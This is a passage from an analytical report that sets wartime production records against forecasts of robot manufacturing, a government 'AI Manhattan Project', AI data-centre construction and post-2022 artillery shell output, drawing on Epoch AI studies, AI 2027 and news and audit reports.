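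Todd's five-year figure assumes no help from AI. He guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past, which would cut the 14 years needed at the wartime rate to between about 17 months and 7 years. On his assumptions, production could therefore reach a billion robots a year within five years, but only if AI made the expansion almost three times as fast as the wartime one. Kokotajlo guessed that reaching a billion a year would take about a year with superintelligence in charge. *AI 2027* gives a much lower figure of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year.

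In an example of slower growth, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for power plants and advanced factories at one to three years, excluding permits. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and used three quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. American aircraft output doubled every ten months, but aircraft plants got their machine tools, metal and workers from the rest of the economy and did not have to build their own successors.

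### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière, who work for the research group Epoch AI, used the wartime record more carefully. They compared output growth before and after a sudden rise in demand in six cases: three wartime military products, synthetic rubber and two examples from the war in Ukraine. The last column of the table shows the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

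| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| World production of small piloted (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
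| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

They conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". Synthetic rubber is well above that range and drones are below it. Rubber is easy to exclude because the industry hardly existed beforehand. The reason for treating drones as less comparable is less clear, since drones are a kind of robot.

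They forecast a robot's growth by multiplying its present annual growth by the acceleration. Output of four-legged robots, for example, doubles about every 10 months, which means it grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2 and by 2.2 gives 5.1, so the doubling time falls to between five and seven months, close to their published range of five to eight.

This method assumes that a product already growing quickly can accelerate as much as one that was barely growing. Output of four-legged robots is already growing as fast as American aircraft output did between 1939 and 1944. Most of the historical cases started with little or no growth, and the exception, American tanks, accelerated by only 1.7. At the top of the forecast range, output of four-legged robots would grow about fivefold a year for three years, faster than any case in the table.

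The forecast for humanoid robots has the same problem. Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 robots a year and output is doubling every nine months. In their forecast, growth then accelerates, and output reaches 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. To reach 30 million, output would have to grow more than fivefold each year. If it grew at the average wartime rate for aircraft, measured by weight, it would reach about 2.4 million a year.

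They based a second estimate on how long factories take to build and on the supply of parts. The next table compares the two estimates for the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Annual output from historical growth rates | Clearly achievable | More ambitious | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
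| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The second estimate is lower for humanoids partly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of rapid growth by the end of 2030. This fits the wartime pattern, in which most large programmes took 12 to 19 months to deliver anything.

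The other limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of one type, and manufacturers make about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times after a demand shock. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, which would cancel much of that growth.

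They found plenty of most other parts. Reducers also require much less precision to make than computer chips. This partly answers the objection that robot joints would take 20 years to mass-produce, although nobody has yet tested these supply chains with an order for millions of robots.

Labour looks like less of a constraint than it was in the war. Factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run them, while the wartime aircraft industry employed almost 2.1 million. But the robot estimate leaves out suppliers' workers, whom the aircraft figure includes, and the robot suppliers would have to grow enormously.

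Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots. Their results are therefore a useful baseline for *AI 2027* but can't refute it. If demand rises at the end of 2027, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027 and factories making 12 million robots a year, of various kinds, by the end of 2028. If most of those were humanoids, superintelligence would have to reach a slightly higher production rate in one year than Denain and Rivière think people might reach in three, which is close to the step Alexander doubted.

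### An AI Manhattan Project

Other forecasters have used the atomic bomb project to estimate how much computing power a government could assemble. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop human-level AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), also written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho asked how large a model such a project could train.

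They began with spending as a share of the economy. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of national output at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year now. At the peak of the Apollo programme to land people on the moon, the space agency NASA received about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Their calculation uses the larger share for three years. It assumes that 80 per cent goes on hardware and that each year's chips do 30 per cent more calculation per dollar. In terms of what money bought in the first year, the hardware is worth

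0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) ≈ $780 billion

Training for 100 days would use about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, assuming 22 billion operations per second for each dollar and allowing for idle time and for faster, less precise arithmetic. Spending the Manhattan Project's actual share would buy half as many operations.

A second calculation used projected sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to estimate that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million of the company's H100 chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. On the existing trend, training runs would reach that size roughly two years later.

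The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts if they were all in one place, more than New York City uses on average. An earlier Epoch AI study found that a power station of over 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. In Berg and Ho's scenario, the government avoids that delay by using power stations that companies had already planned. They count 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity due in 2027 and assume that the government could concentrate enough of it in one region. To get the equipment first, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of others. Berg and Ho compare this to the atomic project's AAA priority rating.

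The comparison works better for power equipment than for chips. The atomic project's AAA priority rating worked because the project took only about 1 per cent of war spending. An AI project on this scale would take a similarly small share of the whole economy but most of the country's AI chips. A high priority would do little to help it get chips, because it would already need nearly everything the suppliers make.

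Most of the expected gain would therefore come from taking computing power away from other users. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the chips would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have, and that this alone would bring progress forward by about a year. In *AI 2027*, the fictional government considers a smaller transfer. It would use the Defense Production Act to give the leading company its rivals' data centres, raising that company's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

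Berg and Ho acknowledge several limits. They assume ample money and political support. A crisis serious enough to produce such a project might include a war over Taiwan, which would cut off much of the chip supply, and a surge in demand could raise prices. Developers also run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time even when chips are plentiful. The Manhattan Project saved time by skipping pilot plants but then had to repair Y-12's magnets after the plant had started. A developer who skipped the smaller experiments would risk finding a serious fault only during the largest run.

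By December 2026 the United States had not pooled its companies' AI chips in a national project. Private spending on AI had continued to grow without one, as the projection of Nvidia's sales assumed. The companies were still competing for chips and power, so there had been no test of whether pooling would yield the extra year that Berg and Ho expected.

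## Where the comparison with AI data centres holds and where it breaks down

The construction of AI data centres, including their chips and power supply, has gone ahead without a national project. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on it in 2026, or 2 per cent of American output, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). That is five times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy at its peak and about a twentieth of the war's. The spending puts less strain on American factories than its size suggests, because chips and servers make up most of a data centre's cost and companies import most of them.

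An economy can devote 2 per cent of its output to data centres without rationing steel or stopping car production. The shortages are in a few specialised products, such as advanced chips, large gas turbines and grid equipment, where the buildout takes up a large share of suppliers' capacity.

### How fast companies build

A data centre is easier to repeat than a bomber. Most of the money goes on thousands of identical servers, and a developer can put up the same building several times on one site, much as a Liberty shipyard built the same ship over and over. Designs change because new chips need different power and cooling, but the builders don't have to scrap 10,000 tools each time, as Ford did at Willow Run.

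The table lists building times from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and from Berg and Ho alongside the wartime average for a new aircraft plant. The "typical" times are rough medians for large developers.

| Project | Months | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus cluster, Memphis | just over 4 | Building the cluster |
| OpenAI's Stargate site, Abilene, Texas | 13 | Switching on the first 147 megawatts |
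| Typical large American data centre | 24 | Project approval to first running chips |
| Typical British data centre | 34 | Project approval to first running chips |
| Typical German data centre | 42 | Project approval to first running chips |
| New American aircraft plant, 1940s | 18 | Approval to first acceptable aircraft |

The case people cite most is Colossus, the cluster that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up in four months. Berg and Ho note that even 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. But xAI used an existing building, a disused appliance factory, and ran mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Four months is a good measure of how fast a company can install and connect servers when it has the chips, but it is little help in estimating how long a new site with permanent power would take.

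Abilene is a better guide because the developers built it from the ground up, although the 13 months cover only the first phase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast it with a smaller data centre in Mumbai that took six years. They count those six years from the purchase of the land, while their typical times leave out land permitting and early planning, so some of the gap comes from counting from an earlier point. None of the modern figures includes the time taken to build the factories that made the chips.

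The typical American data centre takes six months longer to start work than the average wartime aircraft plant did, but it then needs less time to reach full operation. An aircraft plant had to train thousands of people and took another 13 months after starting work. A data centre needs few staff, and its chips can do useful work as soon as they have power. The Abilene data centre received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December.

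### Investors in place of the state

In the summer of 1940 aircraft makers refused to sign contracts until Congress changed the rules on profit and tax, whereas AI companies have needed no such persuasion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and found that opening a year late would cost about $550 million, while doubling the price of its electricity would cost $441 million. On these figures a company should be willing to pay twice the usual price for power to open a year sooner.

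The model depends on assumptions about future revenue, which nobody can check yet. One assumption is that a data centre of this size will earn nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. If customers paid much less for computing, delay would cost less and companies would have less reason to build at all.

Private investors can also withdraw. Developers and their lenders carry the risk that the Defense Plant Corporation took over from wartime manufacturers. Delays increase interest costs, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that they can cause financing deals to fail. Chips are the most expensive part and usually arrive last, so an investor who loses confidence halfway through can still avoid most of the cost. That makes an unfinished data centre much easier to abandon than a half-built bomber plant was.

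A data centre may earn back its cost within several years, but a company that builds a new turbine or transformer factory needs customers for much longer. In 1941 the government could promise to buy whatever the new aluminium and aircraft plants made. AI companies can sign long contracts with suppliers, but those contracts are only as reliable as the companies' own revenue.

### Workers

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, HRD America reported the following month, compared with 10.9 per cent when the country began placing large orders in 1940. An expansion on the wartime scale would therefore have to take most of its workers from other jobs. The AI buildout is far smaller, so the overall shortage of idle workers matters less than the supply of skilled workers such as electricians and power engineers.

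The Manhattan Project could borrow electricians from other employers, but a data centre developer has to outbid those employers. Developers can usually afford to, since wages are a small part of the cost of a data centre. But higher pay mostly moves electricians away from houses, factories and power lines, and adds few new ones at first. Developers can therefore end up competing for workers with the utilities that are supposed to connect their data centres to the grid.

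### Plants that nobody can convert

Car companies could reuse few of their machines for aircraft engines, but their foundries, suppliers and engineers were still useful. The AI buildout has very little idle or civilian capacity of this kind to draw on.

Production of advanced chips is the hardest to expand quickly. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the chips used to train AI models. It depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells equipment able to print the finest patterns. A car factory has nothing either company could use, and an older chip plant has the wrong machines. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That took about four and a half years, roughly three times the wartime average for an aircraft plant.

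Chipmakers have some room to shift production. A plant that makes advanced chips for phones can make them for data centres, just as distilleries could switch from whiskey to industrial alcohol. Switching helps only until the buildout has taken most of the suitable capacity.

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and other engineering firms cannot easily join them because the blades must survive extreme heat. But a developer who cannot get a large turbine can use many small ones, at a higher cost per unit of electricity. The Maritime Commission made a similar choice when it used an old-fashioned engine in the Liberty ship. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend solar power with batteries as another temporary source. The substitutes for advanced chips are much worse. Older chips need more electricity for the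 same work, which worsens the power shortage.

### Suppliers abroad

In the Second World War the United States made most of its own machine tools, metal and engines. The main exception was rubber, which came from Asia. Losing Taiwan's chip plants would cause a longer shortage than losing that rubber did. TSMC took four and a half years to get its Arizona plant running, even with help from its own engineers and suppliers in Taiwan, who might not be available in a war.

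The power grid has a similar but less obvious weakness. POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) describes the grid as heavily dependent on foreign-made equipment, much of it Chinese. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *Make It in America* (2026) that the United States has to close the gap in domestic production of the most critical components. Grid equipment is easier to make than advanced chips, so American manufacturers could probably close that gap sooner than the one in chips.

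Foreign suppliers can also be an advantage while trade continues, because an American developer can buy from the best factories in the world without waiting for anyone to build them at home. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, even a 20 per cent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 per cent of it, would cost a data centre about $172 million, less than a third of the cost of a year's delay. A greater danger than higher prices is that American officials, who can ration what a domestic factory makes, cannot give orders to a factory in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

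### Permits and neighbours

The army could take the land at Oak Ridge, but a data centre developer needs a willing seller, planning permission, environmental permits and a grid connection. The typical American time of 24 months for a data centre excludes land permitting, the stage where wartime powers made the most difference.

Grid connections can take longer than construction. They take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain. The typical British project is quicker because some developers generate their own electricity on site. The American time also comes largely from places with favourable rules, such as Texas rather than California. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition to constrain American projects more tightly in future.

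On-site power also creates disputes. In Memphis, xAI started running turbines at its Colossus data centre without air permits, and residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. xAI's supporters argued that temporary turbines did not need permits. The company saved time by installing the turbines without waiting for the dispute to be resolved.

Wartime projects also met local opposition in the 1940s, as the dispute over housing at Willow Run showed, but opponents had to explain why a local concern should come before the war. Residents who object to a data centre do not have to make that argument, and they may see few local benefits apart from tax revenue.

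If one county refuses a data centre, the developer can often build in another, so local opposition may change where data centres go more than how many there are. But power lines have to cross particular places, so a refusal in one county can hold up a line that serves several others.

### What the government can order

Under the Defense Production Act, companies have to accept priority orders that serve national defence. These orders carry one of two ratings, DO or the higher DX, in a simpler version of the system that broke down in 1942. The act also lets the government allocate scarce materials and help suppliers expand by lending money, guaranteeing loans or promising purchases. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The penalties for cheating under the Controlled Materials Plan were the same, but $10,000 was worth far more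 then.

Congress's definition of national defence is broad enough to include energy and critical infrastructure, and presidents have used the act outside wartime. Berg and Ho count more than 100 uses during the COVID pandemic. A president could probably use the act to move a data centre's turbine order to the front of the queue, although another customer would then wait longer.

The act still gives a president much less power than Roosevelt had in 1942. Its powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices lapsed in 1953. Berg and Ho suggest that a national AI project could requisition nearby power stations under the act, but the project would need other legal authority to do so. The priority power excludes contracts of employment, so officials cannot use it to move electricians between jobs. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market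 only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. The act has no general exemption from environmental review.

The government has recently used the Defense Production Act for the grid mainly to provide funding. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy said in *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) that it intended to spend funds from the act on extra transmission capacity in the two states. Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Boudreau (2026) explains in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the department turned to this money when an infrastructure grant from the Biden years was running out. The government is helping to pay for capacity, as the Defense Plant Corporation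 did, but a power line still needs a route and a permit.

Other emergency orders could slow the buildout. On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the power grid and restricted foreign grid equipment, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as a way to protect the grid. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that the industry supported the aim but thought that rules based on a part's origin rather than its capabilities threatened investment. The effect depends on how the Energy Department applies the order. A strict ban might eventually lead to more American factories, but it would worsen the equipment shortage until they opened.

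The government has also given data centres the lowest priority for electricity. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a federal order in October let an electricity distributor switch its largest customers to their back-up supplies if necessary. Hanford, by contrast, had first claim on emergency power in 1944. Officials in 2026 were trying to maintain supply for everyone else, a sensible priority in peacetime and a sign of how far the buildout is from a wartime programme.

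### Artillery shells since 2022

Ammunition allows a more direct comparison, because the United States has expanded production of much the same product in both periods. In the Second World War, American production of army ammunition peaked a little over three years after the first large orders. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created sudden demand for 155-millimetre shells, the standard Western heavy artillery round. Four years later, the US Army was making just over a third of the shells it had planned.

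The table lists American output alongside the official goals and forecasts of the time. The American figure for 2023 is for capacity, which can be well above what factories make. European officials have also mostly published capacity figures.

| Year | US shells a month | US goal or forecast | European goal or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | just over 25,000 | 100,000 a month in 2025 | 1 million shells for Ukraine by March 2024 |
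| 2024 | 36,000 (July) | 60,000 a month by December | Capacity of 1.7 million a year by December |
| 2025 | – | 100,000 a month by October | Capacity of 2.5 million a year, later 2 million |
| 2026 | 36,000 (March) | – | – |

Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* reported the main American goal for shell production, which was then nearly four times existing capacity. Going from 14,000 rounds a month to 100,000 by October 2025 required output to grow about 1.7-fold a year, much less than the wartime multipliers of 3.0 and 4.4 for all munitions. The army achieved about 1.5-fold growth a year until the middle of 2024, when VSquare cited a forecast of 60,000 rounds a month by that December. Output in March 2026 was no higher than in July 2024.

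The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) examined the shortfall. The next table shows its figures for the factories that make the shells' metal bodies, as given in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Factory | Planned, shell bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
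|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Ontario | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |

Together the factories made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so metal was probably not the only limit. Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that the army had also missed its goal for filling and packing shells. The army expects two new plants and a modernised one in Iowa to raise filling and packing capacity to 140,000 a month by December 2027. In the early 1940s, a shell-filling plant took nine months on average.

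The 155mm artillery plant in Mesquite is the modern counterpart of the wartime plants that accounts of Willow Run leave out. The army gave General Dynamics the contract in November 2022, and the factory opened 18 months later, in May 2024. By March 2026 it had cost the army $469 million and had made no shell bodies that met the contract's specifications. CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026) quotes the inspector general's complaint that the army could have spent the money on other priorities.

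The army had chosen to adapt equipment already available for an older type of shell because officials expected this to be faster than ordering new machines for the current shell, which is slightly longer and heavier. They knew the process was unproven and called it a "high-risk, high-reward" opportunity. They also gave the work to General Dynamics without competition because it had 20 years' experience at Scranton, although staff there said it had been slow and poor at maintenance. The company has since agreed to replace the equipment and spend $200 million of its own money.

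Groves took bigger technical risks at Oak Ridge, but he had other uranium plants if one failed. The army had three other factories making shell bodies, but even if all three had met their targets, they would have supplied only 71,000 a month, so they could not have replaced Mesquite.

Explosives were a separate problem. Reuters' *Years of miscalculations by US, NATO led to dire shell shortage*, an investigation from July 2024, found that the United States had not made TNT since 1986. The last TNT factory in Europe or North America was in Poland. It made about 10,000 tons a year, enough for about a million shells at roughly 10 kilograms each, while the American goal alone was 1.2 million shells a year. The army's back-up plan had relied on a TNT plant in eastern Ukraine, which Russia captured in 2022. Euronews (2025) still counted only the Polish factory.

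### Lost capacity or too few orders?

Weak demand caused the original loss of capacity. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan used little heavy artillery, and by the mid-2010s the United States was making fewer than 3,000 shells a month. For about a year it added none to its stockpile. Factories kept machines that were more than 50 years old. In 2021 cracks in finished shells halved production capacity for months, and a new propellant plant in Virginia was a decade late. Army officials and contractors warned repeatedly that the plants could not expand quickly. A former senior officer told Reuters that "we took the risk because it was assumed industry could surge".

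A lack of orders explains little of the American shortfall after 2022. Congress approved $6 billion for shells and factories, and the army already had a list of improvements to make. Some orders still came late. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) describes a contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa that the army awarded three and a half years after the invasion. But even with the money, the army could not quickly replace worn-out machines at Scranton or get Mesquite's equipment to work.

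Europe's record is harder to judge. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered about half on time, Nordot reported. A Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty investigation, *EU Undershoots 155mm Shell Capacity Target by More Than Half* (2024), estimated that production capacity might be less than half of what officials said. It attributed the shortfall to shortages of powder and explosives and a lack of long-term contracts.

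Officials have since described much faster growth. Kyiv Independent's *Europe boosts artillery ammunition production sixfold in 2 years, NATO chief says* (2025) reported in August that Europe could make six times as many shells as two years earlier and expected to reach 2 million a year by December. If that is right, European capacity multiplied by about 2.4 each year, roughly as fast as American aircraft output grew during the war. But earlier official figures had been too high, and in November the European Commission's *ASAP EU strengthens ammunition production capacity* (2025) still described a capacity of 2 million as an objective.

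Weak orders have held Europe back more than America. In December 2024 the EU's defence commissioner called orders from European governments insufficient and doubted that companies would expand without long contracts, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*. France waited until 12 November 2026, almost five years into the war in Ukraine, to ask its main shell factory to raise output from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029. Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026) adds that France bought 50,000 shells at the same time, which gives the factory some guaranteed work.

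Two weeks later the German arms company Rheinmetall lowered its plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan* (2026). The evidence on whether demand fell is mixed. Earlier in November the company had cut its forecast for the year partly because customers were likely to accept batches of ammunition late, according to Rheinmetall's *Anpassung der Gesamtjahreserwartung aufgrund wahrscheinlicher Verzögerungen bei der Beauftragung für das Boxer-Projekt* (2026). Dow Jones' *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Midterm Forecasts After Order Setbacks* (2026) linked the company's lower sales forecast for 2030 to a cancelled frigate order and a delayed vehicle project.

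In 1941 Roosevelt's government had no overall figure for what it needed, and American planners still had none in 2026. *DOD Munitions*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the army had not based its expansion of shell production on the Defense Department's total requirement. The auditors warned that without an overall plan, the department could pay for more of some munitions than it needs.

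Shell production understates how fast data centres can grow, because shell buyers neglected the industry for decades while AI companies have been spending freely. It is a better comparison for the companies that supply turbines and grid equipment. These suppliers have more orders than they can fill quickly, but like Europe's shell makers, they have to decide how much to expand without knowing whether the orders will last as long as a new factory.
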